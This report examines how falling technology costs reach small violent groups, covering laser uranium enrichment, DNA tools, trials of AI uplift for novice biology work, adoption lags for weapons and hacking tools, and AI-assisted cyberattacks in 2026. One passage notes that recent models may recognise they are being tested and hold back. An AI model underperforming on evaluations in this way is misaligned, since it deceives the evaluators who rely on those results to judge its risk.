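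On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment, which has exclusive rights to use the Silex process for uranium, to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would recover usable uranium from material left over from earlier enrichment, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The company has completed a large-scale demonstration and begun preparing the site, but it has not made a final decision to invest. All commercial enrichment still uses centrifuges.

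Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, puts the plant's cost at $1.76 billion and says production is planned to start in 2030. At full capacity, the plant could supply 47% of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025. We can't infer from this the cost of the smallest laser plant that could supply a weapon, because a commercial plant has to compete on price and produce far more. Details of the process are also classified, so outsiders can't calculate the minimum cost. But the best-funded efforts to make lasers competitive have gone on for more than fifty years, and nothing in the public record suggests a tenfold fall in the cost of enrichment.

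The history of enrichment gives reason to distrust expert expectations, whether optimistic or pessimistic. The Manhattan Project gave up on the centrifuge less than ten years before the Soviet Union made it practical, and lasers have seemed promising for half a century without replacing it. Laser enrichment has gone 54 years without a cost collapse, but one method is weak evidence by itself, since the true rate of collapse could still be as high as about 5% a year. Any count of possible collapses should still include the laser, along with what Acton calls "a long list of enrichment processes" that never became commercially viable.

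A working laser plant could encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment, even if the company keeps every technical detail secret. Acton asks whether proof that the technology is profitable would have that effect. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it worked, and the first explosion revealed that.

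## DNA technology and the limits set by skill

Between 2001 and 2022 the cost of reading a human genome fell from $95 million to about $500, and other DNA tools also became much cheaper. But two scholars of past biological weapons programmes attribute the programmes' failures mostly to missing skills and poor management, which cheaper tools don't fix but AI might. Since 2025 several research groups have compared novices with and without AI.

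### Reading, writing and editing DNA

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has recorded how much the laboratories it funds spend to sequence, or read, a human-sized genome. DataHub republishes these figures in *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

| Date | Cost of a genome | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
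| October 2008 | $340,000 | 95% |
| October 2012 | $6,600 | 63% |
| 2022 | $525 | About 23% |

The cost of sequencing a genome began to fall much faster when laboratories replaced their machines. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the figures from January 2008 onwards are for "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short pieces of DNA at once. Before then, the cost was falling about eightfold every five years, just short of the threshold for a cost collapse. In the five years after October 2007, it fell about a thousandfold, which is clearly a cost collapse. If the old trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $850,000 in October 2012, some 130 times the actual figure. The collapse is not visible in Farmer and Lafond's average fall of 57% a year for DNA sequencing, because that average combines slow years with fast ones.

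The drop in sequencing cost would still have been too small a jump for AI Impacts to record. The cost fell 21-fold in the first year, which would have taken about seven years at the old rate. That put it about six years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts' minimum was ten. When a cost is already falling fast, even a very large drop is only a few years ahead of the trend. Grace noticed that a jump tends to come with lasting faster progress, but the cost of sequencing fell more slowly after 2012 than it had before the break.

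The new machines did a slightly different job from the old ones. They read DNA in short pieces, which are hard to put together without an existing genome as a guide, and NHGRI assumes that laboratories have one. Its figures also leave out most of the later analysis. These differences are far too small to explain a thousandfold fall in cost. The more important limit is that sequencing only reads DNA and cannot produce a weapon.

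Companies also make DNA to order, and their prices have fallen more slowly. They charged roughly $10 per letter of a gene around 2000 and less than ten cents by about 2017. A hundredfold fall in 17 years is about fourfold every five years, so the decline has been steady but below the threshold. Prices may have fallen faster in the early 2000s, but the data from those years are too incomplete to tell.

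Gene editing is the hardest of the three to classify. CRISPR is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, adapted by biologists from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. In June 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could aim it at a sequence of their choice. By January 2013 several laboratories had used it to edit human cells. Within about five years, the non-profit supplier Addgene had sent roughly 100,000 CRISPR samples to more than 3,000 laboratories. CRISPR was attractive partly because it was cheap. The journalist Heidi Ledford reported in *Nature* in 2015 that an older editing tool cost $5,000 or more to order, while a CRISPR experiment could need as little as $30 worth of materials.

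That is a fall of more than 160-fold, but the real drop was smaller because a cheaper rival to the older tool had appeared shortly before CRISPR. The tool probably did become far cheaper, but the total cost of editing probably didn't fall nearly as much, because the tool, like the design of a bomb, is only one part of a project. CRISPR spread in months because thousands of laboratories already had the equipment and trained people that make up the rest of the cost.

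### Why past weapons programmes struggled

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), argue that a lack of it has limited biological weapons programmes more than a lack of materials or published methods. Vogel studied the American team that built a virus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. The experiment alarmed security experts because, in principle, anyone could have ordered the DNA. Vogel found that the work depended on craft skills that laboratory members had learned from one another and that other scientists struggled to reproduce from written instructions.

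Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts as much weight on organisation. Much of the relevant skill belongs to teams, so a programme loses it when secrecy keeps scientists apart or key people leave. Hymans explains the failures of nuclear programmes in much the same way.

Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which ran the largest biological weapons programme in history from the late 1920s until about 1992. At its height the programme employed up to 60,000 people, and Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, put its spending at around $1 billion a year by 1990. It produced weapons in large quantities. But a plant in Kazakhstan took from 1983 to 1987 to make a weapon that another Soviet site had already developed, even though the plant had the documents and experienced staff from elsewhere.

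This is good evidence that skill spreads slowly even with almost unlimited money. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because the Soviet military wanted industrial quantities that met military standards. A group with lower standards might need less skill, but it would also have far fewer people to draw on.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is a closer match. It had tens of thousands of followers, several members with science degrees, and assets that some estimates put near $1 billion. It began working on biological weapons in 1990 and tried to use them several times, but caused no known deaths. Its chemical weapons programme, which started later and cost perhaps $30 million, got further. In March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Even so, the cult's factory for making the gas in bulk never worked properly.

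Aum's biological programme clearly did not fail for lack of money. Its failure is consistent with the tacit-knowledge argument, but it could also be explained by the team's small size, its secrecy, or a leader who valued loyalty above competence. We can't tell from one cult's five-year effort which of these mattered most, and there are few other cases to compare it with because terrorists rarely adopt new kinds of weapon.

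### How long the skills take to learn

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, think the argument treats very different skills as one barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

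They add that very many people already have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, including teenagers, enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only these skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

The disagreement is therefore largely about which skills a dangerous project needs. Aum had several years to learn and still failed, which suggests that basic technique was not enough. SecureBio itself estimates that it takes years to develop the judgement to work out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed. A group working in secret would also have to learn without the teachers that students have.

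AI could change this by taking the teacher's place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix problems with experiments. That finding doesn't establish whether a beginner can use such advice.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of that question took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped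 laboratory, and nobody was allowed to help them.

Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with their biological safety filters turned off. OpenAI's GPT-5 was also available for roughly the last two weeks.

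Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

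The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even so, the upper limit of 2.62 makes a tenfold fall in labour cost unlikely for these tasks with these models. If an organisation pays beginners to attempt this work, and AI makes each one 2.62 times as likely to succeed, the labour cost per success falls by the same factor. The trial can't show whether this holds for a complete project, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

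The result surprised most experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares it with predictions the Forecasting Research Institute had collected from 77 people. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8% and 16%. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work once was for them, as one would expect if much of their skill is tacit.

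### Larger effects on paper

Models of the same generation helped novices much more in tests on paper and on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer computer tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Novices were about four times as accurate with AI as with only the internet. On three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

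The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also come from just ten people. But the gap between novices with and without AI is too large to dismiss.

The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology experiment, and assessed whether the instructions were feasible. The non-experts with AI did much better here too.

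| Trial | What participants did | Effect of AI (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered written and computer problems | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote feasible instructions | 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) |

These figures are on different scales. For example, if 10% of people succeed without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that to 34%, which makes them 3.4 times as likely to succeed. If 50% succeed without AI, the same odds ratio raises that to 82%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing results from such different kinds of study. Even on a common scale, though, the laboratory result would differ from the other two.

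Smaller trials show the same split. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, which found no evidence that AI helped. In another controlled trial it lists, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why the results differ

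Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions for written tests in technical language and include the facts that matter, which users would otherwise have to do themselves. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that even on written tests, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

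Physical skill also matters. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches things that written advice doesn't.

But the models also gave bad advice. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before any manual work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which a model could in principle have done for them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. Manual skill had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom only those 12 finished. Many of the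 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used them.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This probably overstates the gain, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Correct advice might therefore have doubled success on this task at most, and 59% of those with a workable plan still failed, so the results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge.

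Small error rates also compound over long projects. If a task requires 20 decisions and any wrong one ruins it, someone who gets each decision right 90% of the time will succeed 12% of the time. At 95% accuracy the success rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real projects tolerate more mistakes, since people can notice them and try again, as Active Site allowed. But the arithmetic shows how a model could do well on single questions and barely help with a whole project, and how a modest improvement in its accuracy could later make a large difference.

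High test scores are also a poor guide to practical skill. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists score about 22%. Those experts do this work for a living, so the test evidently measures something other than the ability to make experiments work.

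### What newer models can do

All the trials in the table used models from 2025 or earlier, which are now well behind the best. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect a new trial could show a larger effect.

Published trials of 2026 models have mostly tested planning. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans that scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. Anthropic nevertheless treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

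Other companies have found smaller effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a dangerous laboratory project, relying entirely on either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gave them material help. But no group worked without AI, so the trial could only compare the two models with each other, and it was too small for statistical significance.

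A much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion. It reports a randomised trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the trial, 527 teams played attackers, and 67 specialists judged their work without knowing what help each team had received. Overall, the model's help fell below the study's threshold for concern, and biology was the area of least concern. That is reassuring about the plans such teams can write, but the trial didn't test what they could do in a laboratory.

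Progress on written tests may be slowing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assessed OpenAI's November 2026 model, including a version without its biological safeguards. The model was highly capable, but it scored better than earlier models on some tests and worse on others, with no distinct step up. Scores can also understate a model's abilities, because recent models often recognise when they are being tested and may hold back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible reason why one recent model appeared to help less than expected.

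Older written tests often used tidy figures from published papers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks meant to be more like real work. They use raw data from routine experiments, including unclear images and results from failed experiments. A model that reads such data well still needs someone to carry out the experiment.

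Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Active Site's result, published months later, suggests that the risk from those models was lower than many experts had feared, but the companies could not have known this when they had to decide whether to release them.

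Laboratory trials are too slow to solve that problem at the pace companies now release models. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks of sessions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a leading written test. It recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting written test results correctly. It also warns that a trial may understate what AI makes possible, since users need time to learn to use a new model well and other developers need time to build tools around it.

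No one has yet repeated Active Site's trial at a similar size with 2026 models, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median prediction that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked separately to imagine the results of a repeat, they gave a median estimate of 0.3% if only 5% of novices with AI succeeded, and 0.7% if 25% did while the rate without AI stayed at 5%. In their view, then, a fivefold rise in the success rate of novices with AI would only about double the risk, presumably because a novice who can do this work still faces many other obstacles.

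## How long small groups took to use what was available

Criminals were probably using one leaked hacking tool within three weeks of the leak. Small groups took years to turn dynamite and consumer drones into weapons, and there is no public record of a small group enriching uranium for a bomb. The delay between a capability coming within reach of small groups and their using it is the time defenders have to prepare.

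### From dynamite to AI hacking tools

Audrey Kurth Cronin covers dynamite in *Power to the People* (2020), Don Rassler covers drones in *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), and Rajan Basra covers printed guns in *The Future Is Now* (2022). In 2017, Britain's National Audit Office investigated WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) covers the newest case, an AI system that tests a network's security by trying to break into it.

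| Technology | Available from | First known harmful use by a small group | Lag | Scale of harm | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1879 | 12 years | 11 dead in one bombing in 1880 | Cronin |
| Small commercial drones | 2013 | 2016 | 3 years | 2 dead in the first fatal attack, later dozens of attacks a month | Rassler |
| Printed guns | 2013 | 2019 | 6 years | 2 dead, from guns that were only partly printed | Basra |
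| Leaked Windows exploit | April 2017 | By early May 2017 | Under 3 weeks | Over 200,000 computers hit by WannaCry soon afterwards | National Audit Office |
| ARTEX | July 2026 | August 2026 | Weeks | Data on about 67,000 people stolen from South Korean financial firms | FBI |
| Small centrifuge plant | About 1960 | None known | Over 65 years so far | None | Burr |

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and miners and builders were its main customers. Russian revolutionaries began trying to kill the tsar with it in 1879, and Irish republicans bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885. The Irish campaign caused great alarm but killed only a handful of people, including three of the bombers.

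Islamic State was filming from consumer drones by 2014, about a year after the first popular ready-to-fly model went on sale. In October 2016, one of its drones, rigged with explosives, killed two Kurdish fighters. The group governed millions of people at the time, so it had far more resources than most terrorist groups, and smaller groups might have taken longer.

Hackers published the exploit later used in WannaCry, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, on 14 April 2017. The date in the table comes from the security company Proofpoint, which found that somebody, probably a criminal group, had been using the exploit to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers since at least 2 May. The table doesn't use the date of WannaCry itself, which spread 28 days after the leak, because the US and British governments blame it on North Korea, which is not a small actor. The leak gave everyone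 a finished exploit but didn't make new ones cheaper to develop, so it wasn't a cost collapse.

An average of the five completed lags would be misleading, because the table leaves out the cheap technologies that violent groups ignored.

### Two accounts of who adopts

Cronin, a political scientist, distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments control who gets a technology (such as nuclear weapons), from open innovation, in which anyone can buy a technology and adapt it (such as dynamite). She argues that violent groups take up technologies that are cheap, adaptable to many purposes, and easy to get, use and hide. They rarely use the newest ones. This would explain a lag of several years, since a product first has to become common and reliable through use by ordinary customers.

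Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, puts more weight on the adopter. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to change how it recruits and fights. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while many newer ones did, a difference that price alone can't explain.

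The two accounts differ most over technologies that are cheap but take a lot of organisation to use. DNA tools have become far cheaper without any known rise in biological attacks, and even Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money, failed at such attacks. This fits Horowitz's account better. Printed guns fit neither account well, because they need little money and almost no organisation but have killed very few people, probably because most people who want a gun can get a better one. The Halle attacker, who killed two people in Germany in 2019, had home-made guns that kept jamming. Groups compare a new technology with the weapons they already have, so a large fall in its cost may change nothing if the old weapons are still easier to use.

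### Estimating the lag for an attack that hasn't happened

For a capability that no small group has used, researchers have to estimate the risk from its parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for the research organisation GovAI. The study considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It multiplies six quantities:

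expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share able to make a virus × share able to overcome practical obstacles such as detection × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti then asks what would change if a future AI system could coach people in the laboratory and help them plan an attack. The main test is whether the system lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus within three months.

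| Group | People worldwide | Able to make a virus, without and with AI | Would try each year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 and 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03 and 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01 and 0.02 per million |

With these figures, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over a small chance of a catastrophe, so most years would have no deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the study gave slightly lower medians, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

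Most of the increase comes from the graduates. The number of graduates both able and willing to attack rises 22-fold, while the number of such biologists only doubles. The 22-fold rise combines a factor of 11 from ability, which a laboratory trial can measure, with a factor of two from assuming that more graduates would try. No laboratory trial can test that assumption. Righetti gives a low rating to the evidence on how many people would try, and the estimated risk is proportional to that number.

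The case studies help to estimate ability because people who keep trying for longer are more likely to succeed. For the study, Rose Hadshar used public accounts of bomb plots and biological crimes to judge how long the people involved had spent on them. Roughly half had kept going for three months, and between 5% and 45% for a year. There were few cases, so Righetti compared them with other groups. In a dataset of lone attackers, who mostly used guns or explosives, about half had done something as demanding as firearms training. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how quickly ordinary people give up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

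Experts and superforecasters expected would-be bioterrorists to give up sooner, with about 35% lasting three months and 5% a year. Righetti settled on a simple rule that half the people drop out each time the effort required doubles. Under this rule, 32% of those who put in one month would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI system that helped only the most patient people would therefore add little risk. To make a large difference, it would have to help people who would otherwise quit within three to six months.

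Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20%. Dividing the yearly chance of an epidemic by that figure gives the yearly chance of a release, and so a rough estimate of the lag. By this estimate, a lone attacker would release an engineered virus about once in 130 years without AI, and about once in 20 years with AI of the kind described. Both figures are very uncertain. For example, the 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

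Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not reached Righetti's threshold, though it tested mostly undergraduates on different tasks. It found no sign of a ten-point gain but could not quite rule one out, since the success rate was 6.6% without AI and the upper limit with AI was about 17%.

### Does defence keep up?

One argument against expecting a surge in harm is that new technologies have rarely shifted the balance between attackers and defenders for long. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. The share of people killed in war each year has swung widely since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons have changed enormously. One proposed explanation is that most attackers also have something to defend. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect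 their own computers, so a tool that favours attack needn't give anyone a lasting advantage. On this view, anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

Critics offer counterexamples: cannon made castles much less useful, machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War, and tanks later helped attackers. They also argue that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, because governments consider new weapons when deciding whether to fight. If both sides know that attacking has become easier, they may fight more, or negotiate sooner.

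For small groups, the more relevant objection is that individuals can become more dangerous while the balance between states stays the same. One person with a rapid-firing gun can kill far more people in a few minutes than one with a sword. Improvised bombs cost little to make, but armies have spent heavily on protection against them. The argument that attackers also have to defend themselves doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy something and has no territory or business to protect. The historical record is therefore better evidence about wars between states than about terrorism, although it offers some evidence about terrorism too, since Sandberg did not find a strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

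Attackers can also succeed after a defence is available, if they act before the slowest defenders adopt it. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, a month before the leak and two months before the attack. The National Audit Office found that the attack still disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, which had not kept their computers up to date.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

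On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools such as ARTEX with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" and that the attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses. The agency thinks ordinary good security could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

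Hacking is an old capability that AI has made easier, but nobody has shown that it now takes a tenth of the time or money. The FBI reported that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to controlling important accounts in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill could run several complex attacks at once. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given very simple instructions, found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes. Johnson (2026) also reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. These figures come without estimates of the time or money that the same attacks would have taken a year earlier.

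On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The bureau named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

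Investigators attribute the attacks in these British and American cases to AI, but some details are uncertain. The FBI's alert on ARTEX described an attack on a backup service that gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers. A reprint of the alert, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports only "attempted sign-ins" to that many. The attackers aren't all small groups, since the FBI has warned that state-sponsored hackers use ARTEX too.

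The link between AI and a rise in reported data breaches in Japan is an inference. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with 303 in the whole of September (about ten a day). Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives these figures but does not mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, makes the connection, reporting that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools.

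Reports may also have risen much faster than attacks, because a company and its breached contractor may both report the same breach, and one attack on a shared service can affect many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one provider that exposed data from about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received between April and mid-October. On the other hand, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Something clearly changed in October, but the count can't show how much of the change was due to AI.

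Some suspected uses of the tool have no evidence behind them. In mid-November, failures hit Microsoft services, American banks and air traffic just as the FBI published its first alert. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these failures to the tool, and that several had ordinary technical causes.

### One writer's change of mind

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos Preview for anyone to download. People had been able to download GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered about as capable, for more than a month, and there was little public evidence of harm. A burst of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October".

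On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected companies to go through an expensive and difficult period of repairing their software, but still did not expect public infrastructure to collapse, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and defenders can use open models too.

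The NCSC's account supports Lambert's view that AI has sped up existing kinds of attack. But a month without public evidence was a weak reason for reassurance, because attacks are reported well after they happen. Hackers were misusing ARTEX by August, but the FBI didn't publish its alert until mid-November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as 3 November, experts had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September.

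These attacks fit both accounts of adoption. ARTEX was free, ran on cheap models and came from a developer who meant it for legitimate security tests, so it is a good example of Cronin's open innovation. Using it took little money or organisation, so Horowitz's theory also predicts fast adoption. The NCSC had forecast that AI tools would very probably enable more groups, including non-state ones, to break into computers.

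Horowitz's theory is more useful for predicting what may happen next. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they coordinate AI agents and tools, and no longer in technical skill. Horowitz's theory implies that this organisational demand would slow adoption. But tools like ARTEX do much of the coordinating, so this obstacle may not last long for attacks that need only a computer.

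### Why software takes weeks and weapons take years

Anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost. ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but others had already copied it, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet. An attacker who fails to break into a computer also loses little and can try the next one seconds later, often from another country. Someone whose bomb or laboratory experiment fails loses materials and weeks of work and may attract the police.

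The number of people who want to use a capability matters as much. Many criminals make a living from stolen data and ransom payments, so a better hacking tool has users immediately. They also have a reason to hurry, because an exploit works on fewer targets as defenders install the fix. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who want to kill usually have easier ways to do it. Hardly anyone gives up on a tool that works in an afternoon, but by Righetti's rule, 92% of the people who had put a month into a weapon that takes a year would quit before finishing it.

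Printed guns show how much of the delay comes from the physical work. People downloaded the design for the first fully printed pistol about 100,000 times within two days of its release in May 2013. The Halle attack came more than six years later, and the attacker's guns were made mostly of metal.

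## Falling costs in AI and who they reach

AI models get cheaper to train and run every year. How soon small groups can afford a dangerous capability depends mainly on how fast costs fall, but also on whether groups with small budgets benefit as much as those with large ones. Researchers' estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

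Training an AI model takes a huge amount of computation. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain who benefits as training gets cheaper. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of the same computation. More people can then afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone's existing budget buys a better model (the performance effect). The developers with the most money therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others follow once the cost has fallen. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order.

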